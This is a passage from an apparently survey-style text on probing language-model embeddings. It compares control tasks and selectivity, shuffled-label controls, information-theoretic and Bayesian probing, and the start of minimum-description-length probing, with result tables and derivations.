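| Heads, one hidden layer | 92.3 / 93.0 / −0.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 84.3 / 6.2 |
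| Heads, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 92.0 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 93.5 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 / 3.0 |

(The paper's running text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but in its table that figure belongs to the dropout setting.)

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control-task accuracy by 21.6 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP's greater expressive power may explain its small gain on the real task. The linear probe also memorised random labels, well enough to get 71 percent of the control tokens right. Papers overstate these findings when they cite the study for the claim that linear probes are too simple to learn a task themselves, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) does.

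On the real dependency edge task, the MLP with two hidden layers beats the bilinear probe by 4.9 points, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot access some information about syntactic trees. They accept that a researcher might choose an MLP for this reason, provided its settings are tuned for selectivity, so their method doesn't always favour the weakest probe.

Selectivity also doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the encoder and how much from the probe. A selectivity of 26 doesn't mean that the encoder contributed 26 of the 97 points of accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work, describes the aim as not overestimating the degree to which high accuracy reflects the embeddings.

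### What makes a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang varied five constraints on the probe, and shrinking the hidden layer worked well. Cutting an MLP from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points but control-task accuracy by 12.2 points. For dependency edges, 50 units were enough. They conclude that the usual probes, with hundreds of hidden units, have far more capacity than necessary.

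The 10-unit probes also show that counting weights is a poor way to measure capacity. The "linear" probe in the last column of the table squeezes its input through 10 intermediate values without a non-linear step, so it has 10 × 1,024 + 45 × 10 = 10,690 weights, leaving out constants. An MLP with one layer of 10 hidden units has exactly as many. Yet the linear probe scores 64.0 on the control task and the MLP 80.6. (One sentence of the paper gives the MLP 45 hidden units, but the table's caption and the discussion of the results both give 10.)

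Cutting the training data also made the tagging probes more selective, which suggests that tags take fewer examples to learn than arbitrary word labels. For dependency edges, it reduced accuracy on the real task too much. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, improved selectivity at the right strength, especially for edges, but that strength was hard to predict. Stopping training early did little for tagging and helped the MLPs somewhat on edges.

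Dropout, the most popular method at the time, switches off a random share of a network's inputs and hidden units at each training step. It made the bilinear probe much more selective, but at a rate of 0.4 it lowered the selectivity of both tagging MLPs. Hewitt and Liang point out that reducing the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual purpose of such methods, isn't enough to make a probe selective. This may be because the word labels memorised for the control task are still correct in the test sentences, so a method that helps a probe generalise can also help it on the control task. With dropout, the control accuracy of the two-layer tagging MLP rose from 93.2 to 94.1. Dropout also leaves plenty of room for memorising, because a layer of 1,000 units still has about 600 active at each step.

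Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of ten linear and ten MLP tagging probes. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, which the annotators had marked as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect, but did not test, that the MLP detects plurality and proper-noun status separately and combines them into a label that the encoder never formed.

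### Two layers of ELMo and an untrained network

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the first layer represents parts of speech better or just makes the word easier to identify. They also probed an untrained recurrent network that takes ELMo's context-free word vectors as input and mixes in context without having learned how to use it. The table gives accuracy on the real task, with selectivity in brackets.

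| Embeddings | Tags, linear | Tags, one hidden layer | Heads, bilinear | Heads, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 (20.6) | 97.1 (1.6) | 79.9 (−4.3) | 86.5 (−9.0) |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 (26.0) | 97.3 (4.5) | 89.7 (6.7) | 92.5 (−1.0) |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 (31.4) | 97.0 (8.8) | 84.5 (6.2) | 89.5 (1.4) |

By accuracy alone, layer 2 looks no better for tagging than the untrained network, and the MLP does 0.1 points worse on it. But the linear probe's control accuracy, which is the difference between the two numbers in each cell, falls from 75.7 on the untrained network to 71.2 on layer 1 and 65.2 on layer 2. Word identity is evidently harder to read from layer 2. Since probes still tag about as well from that layer, Hewitt and Liang infer that the probes must rely on something the encoder has computed.

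This inference is reasonable but loose. A probe that can memorise labels for 65 percent of the tokens in layer 2 still has access to a lot of information about word identity, and very common words such as "the" have one usual tag that is easy to learn. The bilinear probe is also an exception to the paper's claim that every probe is more selective on layer 2 for both tasks, with a selectivity of 6.2 on layer 2 and 6.7 on layer 1.

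### Should a probe lose credit for memory?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs controlled baselines but reject the control task. They object that its structure removes ambiguity, since "love" is always a noun or always a verb in the control task, while in English it can be either. Combined with random labels, this makes the task rather trivial and unlike language. A lookup table with no learned parameters solves it optimally by returning the label each word had in training, or the most common label if the word is unfamiliar.

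A lookup table also does well on the real task, as the lexical baselines in edge probing showed, so testing for memorisation makes sense if the worry is that the probe has learned each word's usual tag. But the objection does expose a gap. If the earlier probe, which contains a complete parser and reads a copied sentence, could only learn to rename the parser's tags, it would still tag 95 percent of words correctly. It would do badly on the control task, because words with the same tag have different random labels and renaming can't separate them. The probe would therefore be highly selective even though it did all the grammatical analysis itself. A control task tests how well a probe can memorise word types, but not how much it can compute from context.

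Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should count against a probe. Knowing a language takes a great deal of memory, for example to learn words, and choosing probes by selectivity favours those that memorise poorly. This would be a strong objection if the probe were a model of a speaker, but its purpose here is to show what the encoder has stored. A probe that learns from 40,000 annotated sentences that "the" is a determiner has learned something about the annotations, whether or not the encoder already had that information. The objection has more force where the encoder stores a property word by word, in no general pattern, because a probe without much memory would then miss information that the embeddings contain.

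In their remaining criticism, Pimentel and colleagues read the two examples above, the mislabelled plurals and the second layer of ELMo, as reasons to use a stronger probe. They argue that more accurate probes make fewer errors overall and so are less likely to misrepresent what the embeddings hold, and that the linear probe's result for layer 2 shows only that the information there may be more accessible. Both arguments follow from their view that probing measures information, which makes the best-performing probe always the right choice. But if the aim is to find out what is easy to read from the embeddings, greater accessibility is what probing is meant to detect.

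*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that selectivity, when measured with cross-entropy instead of accuracy, approximates the same quantity as the criterion of Pimentel and colleagues, with very similar errors. The experiments support this only weakly. Across probes, the rank correlation between selectivity measured by accuracy and the other criterion was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion were just as low, between 0.06 and 0.18. The choice of score therefore seems to affect which probe ranks best about as much as the choice of criterion.

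### The edge probe on a control task

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, supply the measurement missing from the original edge-probing work. They trained an edge probe with 512 hidden units on GPT-2 embeddings and gave it a control task in which each distinct word had a random tag. They compared it with a linear probe and with a new method that puts 200 trainable vectors in front of the text and has the frozen GPT-2 predict the label from the combined input. They ran all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

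| Probe | Trained GPT-2, tags | Trained GPT-2, control | Random GPT-2, tags | Random GPT-2, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Edge probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The edge probe's "limited expressive power" was enough to correctly predict 70 percent of the random labels after a single pass through the training data, 21 points more than the linear probe. Part of the difference may come from the input, since the edge probe used a mix of all the layers and the linear probe used only the last.

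The prompting results were meant to show that prompting learns little on its own as a probe. On the random network, prompting barely beat always guessing the most common tag, which gives 12.58 percent accuracy. But its control accuracy on the trained network was the highest of the three methods, which makes it the least selective. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trace the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks, that control accuracy depends only on the probe because the labels are random. When they replaced the trained network with the random one, control accuracy fell for every method, so it also depends on the embeddings.

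They are right about this, which is a reason not to treat control accuracy simply as a measure of a probe's capacity. The point is less of a problem for Hewitt and Liang, who had already explained differences between ELMo's layers by how easily a probe can identify words. Selectivity describes a probe together with a set of embeddings. The prompting method is also hard to assess this way, because its trainable vectors influence the computation in every layer of GPT-2. When it memorises a random label, GPT-2 does part of the computation, so there is no separate probe whose capacity one could measure.

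Random weights can make word labels either harder or easier for a probe to memorise. The labels were harder to memorise from GPT-2 when its weights were random, but in the ELMo experiments they were easier to memorise from the untrained network than from either trained layer. A likely reason is that the untrained network still received ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas the random GPT-2 had no trained parts.

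### Why shuffled labels are no substitute

Many recent papers replace the control task with a simpler check, shuffling the labels among individual examples and retraining the probe. Barez and colleagues describe control tasks in nearly these terms, as assigning random labels to inputs, and don't mention that all tokens of a word type must share a label. Without that rule, the test no longer measures what the probe can learn.

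Suppose that label c makes up a share p_c of the shuffled test labels, and that a probe predicts c for a share q_c of the test examples. Because the shuffled labels have nothing to do with the embeddings, the probe's expected accuracy is

Σ q_c p_c ≤ the largest p_c

With three equally common labels, this score is exactly one third for a probe of any size. A large probe may memorise every training label, but that doesn't help it on the test set. Subtracting this score from the real one therefore gives accuracy minus chance. Hewitt and Liang draw the same distinction between their tasks and earlier experiments that gave each example its own random label. Those experiments did measure capacity, because they tested how well a network could fit its training examples.

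*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trains probes on 13 language models, ranging from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, to predict one of three states of the evidence in a question-answering system. Accuracy ranges from 0.69 to 0.91 on the real labels and from 0.326 to 0.341 when the labels are shuffled. Even a classifier that could separate any classes would have scored one third on shuffled labels, so the gap doesn't support the paper's claim that its classifier isn't just separating arbitrary classes.

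The problem is easier to miss in *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026), because it cites the 2019 paper, calls its check a control task and reports selectivity. Its linear probes read 2,048-coordinate vectors from a model that answers questions about images, and predict the answer's letter, A to D. For the control, the researchers give each of the 191 questions a random letter and use five-fold cross-validation, so each probe trains on about 153 questions and is tested on the rest. With so many more coordinates than examples, a linear probe can generally fit any assignment of letters to its training questions. The control can't detect this capacity, because no question appears in both training and test. A selectivity above 25 points therefore shows only that the real labels are predictable, although the researchers take it to rule out capacity as an explanation.

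*Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, which preserves any pattern that depends only on position. On a task where the network must track whether a count is odd or even, its control probes score between 0.498 and 0.502, against a baseline of 0.5. This shows that position alone doesn't explain the probe's success, but here too a much stronger probe would have had the same control score.

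Shuffling is still a useful check if researchers interpret it correctly. It can reveal uneven label frequencies, a leak between training and test data, or an error in the code. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and correctly describes this as a test of whether performance depends on the link between labels and embeddings, and not just on label balance or the fitting procedure. A control was also useful in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), where MLP probes for an object's colour had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 82 percent of the time in all six models, but the control probes did as well or better. Since there are few common colour words, ten guesses probably cover most of them whatever the embeddings contain. The control prevented six false findings, most likely by exposing an easy scoring rule rather than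 an overly powerful probe.

### Finding the right unit to randomise

To measure memorisation, a control task needs a unit that occurs in both training and test data, and for tagging the word type is an obvious choice. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, used the original method in six languages and found positive selectivity in every layer for all but Igbo. They link Igbo's negative values to how little related text the models had seen. That may be right, but negative selectivity only means that the probe predicted random word labels more accurately than real tags. Vocabulary size and how often each word recurs could also affect this.

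Aduah and Meyer did not find a suitable unit to assign random labels to in their other tasks. Word-level labels make no sense for classifying whole news articles, and they found no obvious way to extend the method to named entities, which can span several words. They used models with random weights as a baseline instead. Edge probing with phrases has the same difficulty. A phrase such as "strawberry ice cream" may occur only once in a dataset, which would make its random label impossible to predict at test time.

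Mehrafarin and Konstas based their control tasks on position in the reasoning chain. They took the hidden states of a language model while it reasoned step by step, and inserted each one into a run of the same model that had to answer immediately. A linear probe had to predict which states led to the correct answer. Earlier states did so more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position in the chain. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, so that every position kept its success rate.

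A probe can learn either control and apply it to new questions, because the same positions recur. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over 25 tasks was 0.836 for the real probe, 0.615 for the random position labels and 0.552 for the shuffled labels. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. Position can't account for most of the result. But each state also belongs to a particular word, such as a number or "therefore", and some words may be more likely than others to lead to the answer. A probe could learn this, and neither control would detect it.

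Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that they don't need a control task. They trained linear probes to predict how many times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising each word's count. They are right that the standard control task would be pointless here, because a probe can't predict random labels for words it hasn't seen.

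However, splitting the data by word rules out only the memorisation of whole words. "Distribution" and "distributions" are different words with the same number of i's, so a probe could carry the count from one to the other unless related forms stay in the same part of the data. Tokenisers also break long words into pieces, and a word's count is the sum of the counts for its pieces. If the embedding recorded which pieces a word contained, a linear probe could learn a count for each piece and add them up, even if the encoder had not counted the letters. Datta and colleagues partly address this with a separate experiment on single tokens, in which no token appears in both training and test data. A control that assigned a random number to each piece, and labelled each word with the sum, would test the same possibility for longer words.

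Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used control tasks to follow 12 properties through the training of two Pythia models, at 19 checkpoints each. The control scores hardly changed during training, so for many properties, including parts of speech and named entities, the selectivity curve had nearly the same shape as the curve of real scores, only lower. Replacing selectivity with the real scores changed little in their main analysis, which compares the timing of two events in training. Selectivity is more informative when word identity becomes easier or harder to read from the embeddings, as it did between the layers of ELMo.

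Their study also shows that the absolute values can mislead. For two syntactic properties, a word's depth in the tree and the length of its dependency edge, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because the probes predicted random labels for words better than the true ones. Yet it rose steadily as the models trained. For statistics about short sequences of tokens, selectivity was higher than the real score, which was R², the share of variance that the probe predicts. No sequence appeared in both training and test data, so the control probes did worse than predicting the average, and subtracting their negative R² raised selectivity.

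Wang and colleagues used a control task to test a probe for subject–verb agreement. The probe reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural, while the control task gives a random label to the last token before the verb. They also calculated the accuracy possible from memorising the most common answer for each last token. This was 84.7 percent, compared with 66.9 percent for always choosing the more common answer overall. A probe must therefore score above 84.7 percent for its accuracy to show that it used anything earlier in the sentence. Control accuracy alone would not have provided that threshold.

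## The case for the strongest probe available: probing as measuring information

Researchers use control tasks because they want to keep a probe's ability to learn in check. In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers should instead use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex it is. People often describe probing as finding out how much information embeddings hold about a property, and Pimentel and colleagues start their argument by defining "information" as Claude Shannon did in 1948.

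### Uncertainty in bits

Let T be the label of a word drawn at random from a text, such as its part of speech, and let p(t) be the probability of label t. The entropy of T is the average uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the embedding:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Two equally likely tags give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The English data in the 2020 study had 16 tags and an entropy of 3.61 bits, a little below the 4 bits that 16 equally likely tags would give.

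Now let R be the word's embedding. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for an ideal reader who sees the embedding and knows the true probability of every label given that embedding. Mutual information is the difference:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

For example, suppose that "blind" is an adjective half the time and a verb the other half, so H(T) is 1 bit, and that its embedding takes only two values. The word is a verb in 90 percent of cases with one value and an adjective in 90 percent of cases with the other. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits, so the embedding carries 0.53 bits about the tag.

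### Why a better probe gives a better estimate

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t | r) for real embeddings, so nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. A probe supplies its own probabilities q(t | r), and its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t | r) over real examples. Subtracting the conditional entropy from the cross-entropy gives

H_q(T | R) − H(T | R) = E[log₂ (p(t | r) / q(t | r))]

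where E is the average over words and their labels. The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Therefore

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

In the example with "blind", a cautious probe that always assigns the likelier tag a probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy of 0.64 bits, so the mutual information is at least 0.36 bits. An overconfident probe that assigns 0.99 gives a weaker bound of 0.32 bits. Only a probe that assigns 0.9 gives a bound equal to the true value, 0.53 bits. All three probes label 90 percent of cases correctly, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them.

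Every probe gives a lower bound on the information in the embedding, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. Restricting the probe to a smaller family can't improve the estimate, because the best probe in that family can at most match the best one in the larger family. Apart from chance variation in the test sample, even a probe that contains a complete parser can't score better than the information in the embedding allows. A low score from a strong probe is also better evidence that the information is missing, since a weak probe may score low only because it is weak.

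The inequality is a reason to prefer the probe that performs best, whatever its size. Pimentel and colleagues summarise this as "Bigger Probes are Better", a slight overstatement, since a large probe can overfit its training data and then have a higher cross-entropy on new sentences than a small one. They did select probes by performance: for each estimate they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen depths, widths and dropout rates, and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

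### Why embeddings hold as much information as the sentence

The data-processing inequality is a standard theorem which says that applying a function to data can't increase the information in it. For any function f,

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Pimentel and colleagues apply it twice. Let S be the sentence and BERT(S) its sequence of embeddings. BERT computes the embeddings from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about a label than the sentence does. But if different sentences always get different embeddings, some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence from them, and the inequality also applies to that function:

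I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. The embeddings hold exactly as much information about parts of speech, or about anything else, as the plain text.

The proof assumes that every contextual embedding is unique, meaning that no two tokens get the same vector if they differ in sentence or position. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, which makes it infinitely unlikely that two tokens share a vector. This shows that every token could have its own vector, but not that the encoder gives it one. Fixed word vectors lie in the same kind of space, yet they give "blind" the same vector in every sentence.

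The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, described earlier, closes this gap for decoder-only transformers, which do not include BERT. The assumption as written is false for a left-to-right model, because "love" has the same embedding in "love is blind" and "love is kind". The theorem still holds because it requires only that the whole sequence of embeddings identify the sentence.

The 2020 argument also doesn't account for the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even after rounding their models' weights to four bits, but the gaps between embeddings can be very small. The smallest distance between the embeddings of any two of their 100,000 prompts was 0.001 in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 in the last. Both differences count in full toward mutual information, although the first would be much harder for a trained probe to use.

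### Control functions and gain

To put an estimate in context, Pimentel and colleagues compare it with what remains after a control function. This is a function c that discards part of the embedding's content on purpose. Theirs keeps only the identity of the word. It maps the embedding of "blind" back to the word "blind" and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the information lost in this step:

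G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

The gain is never negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals the information the embedding adds once the word is known, so it serves the same purpose as the comparison with a lexical baseline in edge probing, but is measured in bits.

With perfect probes, the gain would be how much information the rest of the sentence adds to the word itself. Pimentel and colleagues point out that this is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and would be the same for every encoder with unique embeddings. Researchers would therefore learn nothing about BERT from a perfect probe.

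### Eleven languages

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. They tested parts of speech and dependency labels, which name the relations between words and their heads. One control replaced each word with its vector from fastText, fixed word vectors trained on large amounts of text. The table shows BERT's estimated gain over this control, in bits and as a percentage of H(T).

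| Language | Parts of speech | Dependency labels |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Korean | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Indonesian | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Urdu | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |
| Marathi | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Telugu | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Czech | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| Basque | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Finnish | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
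| Tamil | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Turkish | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |

BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, which makes tagging a poor test of contextual embeddings. BERT gained on dependency labels in every language, but by 12.2 percent at most.

These percentages make context look less useful than it is, because they are shares of the total entropy. In English, the fastText probe had reduced the uncertainty about the dependency label from 4.48 bits to 1.00, so no encoder could have gained more than the remaining 1.00 bit, or 22 percent of the total. BERT reduced the uncertainty to 0.45 bits, removing more than half of what was left, and accuracy rose from 78 to 91 percent.

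The negative values need an explanation, since the true gain can't be below zero. The researchers could only estimate it by subtracting one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and both probes fall short of the ideal reader:

estimated gain = G + KL of the control probe − KL of the BERT probe

The estimated gain is negative if the BERT probe's shortfall is greater than the control probe's shortfall plus the true gain. In Turkish, the BERT probe's shortfall must have been at least 0.13 bits larger than the control probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this difference to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set.

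The positive estimates contain the same kind of error, and a second control shows how large it can be. In this control, each word had its own vector, which started out random and which the probe adjusted during training. Because the vector identifies the word, in theory it holds at least as much information about the tag as the fastText vector does. Yet in English the probe was left with 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the tag with these vectors and 0.39 bits with fastText. In Tamil the figures were 1.57 and 0.47. Since fastText can have no true advantage, these differences come entirely from the probes' shortfalls, and the English difference of 0.25 bits is larger than BERT's estimated tagging gain of 0.16. This is probably because a probe can learn nothing about the vector of a word that never occurs in its training data, whereas fastText gives similar vectors to similar words.

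### What the definition leaves out

If "encodes" means mutual information, the argument for the strongest probe is sound. But by that definition, the raw sentence encodes parts of speech exactly as well as BERT does. So do the copying encoder and a decoder-only transformer with random weights, since both preserve the whole sentence.

The equation for the bound shows where this leaves a comparison between encoders. Rearranged, it gives the probe's score as

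H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

For encoders that preserve the whole sentence, the first two terms on the right are the same, so any real difference between their scores must come from the KL term, which measures the probe's failure to match the ideal reader. Researchers can try to eliminate that term by using the best possible probe. If they succeeded, all these encoders would get the same score, and probing would no longer reveal the differences it was meant to find.

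Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they end by recommending that researchers pursue *ease of extraction* instead of concentrating on probe size or information. They don't define the term. They argue that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because an MLP with one hidden layer can represent any function over a bounded range if the layer is large enough. The only earlier work they cite as a possible attempt at a definition is *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which measures information relative to a fixed family of predictors.

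The data-processing inequality remains useful as a ceiling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, pairs it with a floor, the score that simple features of the input text already allow, and reports how far a probe gets from one to the other:

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some published probes barely outperform a classifier that sees only the text. Probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with 94 to 98 percent accuracy, but a classifier that saw only short sequences of words or characters from the conversations reached 92 to 98 percent. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so, as Garg notes, the scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents them. Other probes far outperform a text-only classifier. Probes trained to recognise true statements about the sizes of numbers also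 correctly classified 97 percent of statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier trained on the wording alone did no better than chance.

Garg's floor is informative only because it is deliberately restricted. In the board game Othello, the list of moves determines the position, so an unrestricted floor would predict every square correctly from the moves, and no probe of a model trained on Othello games could show anything beyond the input. Garg's floor uses which player placed each disc but does not compute which discs later moves flipped, and it reaches 80 percent accuracy. One published linear probe, which predicted whether each square was black, white or empty, scored only 74 percent.

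Pimentel later helped to show that the same problem affects methods that intervene on a model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers learn a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, then change a variable through the map and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Under assumptions that again include unique embeddings, the paper proves that an unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

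The experiments also included networks that couldn't solve the task, which was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Non-linear maps achieved perfect agreement with an algorithm for this task even in language models with random weights, while linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say that the probing literature never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy, and that intervening on the model doesn't remove the need to balance them.

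### A defence of the two explanations

Zhu and Rudzicz replied to the 2020 paper within months, in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They use the equation above to argue that Hewitt and Liang were right to ask whether the embeddings encode structure or the probe has learned the task. Cross-entropy can be low, they say, either because mutual information is high, meaning the embeddings are rich, or because the KL term is low, meaning the probe has learned the task.

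The equation splits the probe's cross-entropy into the conditional entropy, H(T) − I(T; R), and a KL term. Neither can be negative, so both must be low for the cross-entropy to be low. The best English tagging probe on BERT achieved a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits, so each term was at most 0.23 bits, which means that the embedding was informative and the probe had learned to use it. The equation does not distinguish a parser reading a copied sentence from a linear probe reading tags that the encoder has already worked out, because in both cases the information is high and the KL term is low. It does help in comparing two scores, because it shows that they can differ through either term.

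Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that control tasks and control functions are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. Their derivation assumes that the control label is independent of the embedding, but in the control tasks Hewitt and Liang defined, the word type determines the label. If the word "blind" can be identified from its embedding, so can its control label, which makes the mutual information between the embedding and the label as high as it can be. If the two were independent, no probe could do better than guessing the most common label, yet a linear probe on ELMo got 71 percent of the control labels right. Independence would hold if the labels were shuffled among individual examples, but that would test something else.

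Part of the derivation survives the correction. Suppose that we measure selectivity as the cross-entropy on the control task minus the cross-entropy on the real one. If the embedding identifies the word, an ideal reader has no uncertainty about the control label, so the whole control loss is a KL term, KL_c. This gives

selectivity = I(T; R) − H(T) + KL_c − KL

which is still mutual information plus a constant and two error terms, as Zhu and Rudzicz say. The claim of equivalence does not survive. To reach it, they treat KL_c as irrelevant because, under independence, it depends only on the label frequencies. With word-type labels, KL_c shows how badly the probe memorises, which is the very thing that the control task is there to measure. They also assume that the control function leaves no information about the tag. In the English data of Pimentel and colleagues, it left most of it, since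 fastText vectors alone cut the uncertainty from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

The experiments don't support the claim either. The rank correlations between selectivity and gain were at most 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings, so one ranking accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the other. Zhu and Rudzicz describe this as high agreement because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated about as weakly. That comparison shows only that all of these rankings are unstable. The derivation concerns selectivity and gain when both use cross-entropy, and Zhu and Rudzicz don't include that correlation among the three they report.

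The two criteria did agree on some practical points. By both, a little weight decay helped, and probes with a single hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than the simplest ones. But this evidence does not fully support the description in Belinkov's review of the two criteria as "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically".

### Information for a reader with limited data

A more substantial revision came from one side of the original dispute. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, concede that the 2020 analysis described only what happens with unlimited data, where there would be no point in using a pre-trained encoder at all. They replace the ideal reader with one that has to learn. This reader, a Bayesian agent, begins with prior beliefs about how embeddings and labels are related, updates them on a set d_N of N labelled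 examples, and then predicts new labels. The Bayesian mutual information is

I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N)

Both terms on the right are cross-entropies. They measure how surprised the agent is, on average, by the actual labels, first without the embedding and then with it.

Unlike Shannon's mutual information, this quantity changes as the agent sees more examples. It also doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so an encoder can make more information available than the plain sentence does. It can also be negative. Suppose the label is a fair coin toss and the embedding records the result of a second, unrelated toss. The true mutual information is zero. An agent that starts out believing the two tosses match two thirds of the time has an average surprise of 1.085 bits with the embedding and 1 bit without it, so the embedding gives that agent −0.085 bits of information.

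As the number of examples grows, the Bayesian value approaches the true mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth. Otherwise, it approaches the most information that the agent's family of predictors can extract. The important comparison between encoders is therefore how quickly this value rises as examples are added.

Pimentel and Cotterell drew these curves for English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using training sets that ranged from a single example to all the available data. The probes were linear or had up to two hidden layers. They extracted information slowly from random word vectors, but the amount approached that from fastText as the data increased, most clearly in English, as the theory predicts for two sets of vectors with the same true information. For English tagging, information was easier to extract from ALBERT, a smaller variant of BERT, than from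 BERT or RoBERTa, another variant. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT was about as informative as fastText for tagging.

With very few examples of English dependency relations, the measured information was negative for embeddings from BERT and its relatives but positive for fastText's. A probe trained on only those examples would have predicted better from the label frequencies alone than from the BERT embeddings. Pimentel and Cotterell explain that a probe with a weak prior easily overfits when the embeddings have many dimensions.

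They call it arbitrary to study only linearly encoded information, and prefer to limit the reader's data instead of its form. But when data are limited, the reader's conclusions depend more on its prior, which someone also has to choose. They used MLPs with a broad bell-shaped prior on the weights, and approximated the reader's updated beliefs by the most probable setting of those weights. A prior that favoured small weights more strongly might have reduced the overfitting and raised the curves for BERT at the low end. Limiting the data therefore replaces the choice of probe with a choice of prior. That choice matters most when data are scarce, which is also when the differences between embeddings are easiest to see.

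## The case for counting the probe's complexity as a cost

Control tasks give researchers a reason to use small probes, while the information-theoretic argument gives them a reason to use large ones. A third option is to allow a probe of any size but add a penalty for its complexity to the score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this penalty in bits so that they can add it to the uncertainty that the probe leaves about the labels. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still advise researchers to consider this kind of evaluation.

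### Sending the labels from Alice to Bob

Alice and Bob both have the embeddings x₁ to xₙ of n words, but only Alice has their labels y₁ to yₙ. She wants to send the labels to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she doesn't use the embeddings, each label takes log₂ K bits. Hewitt and Liang's training data has 950,028 words and 45 tags, so sending the tags this way would take 5.5 bits per word, or about 5.2 million bits.

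A probe can make the message shorter. If Alice and Bob share a trained probe that gives the correct label a probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ), she can send all the labels in

L = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

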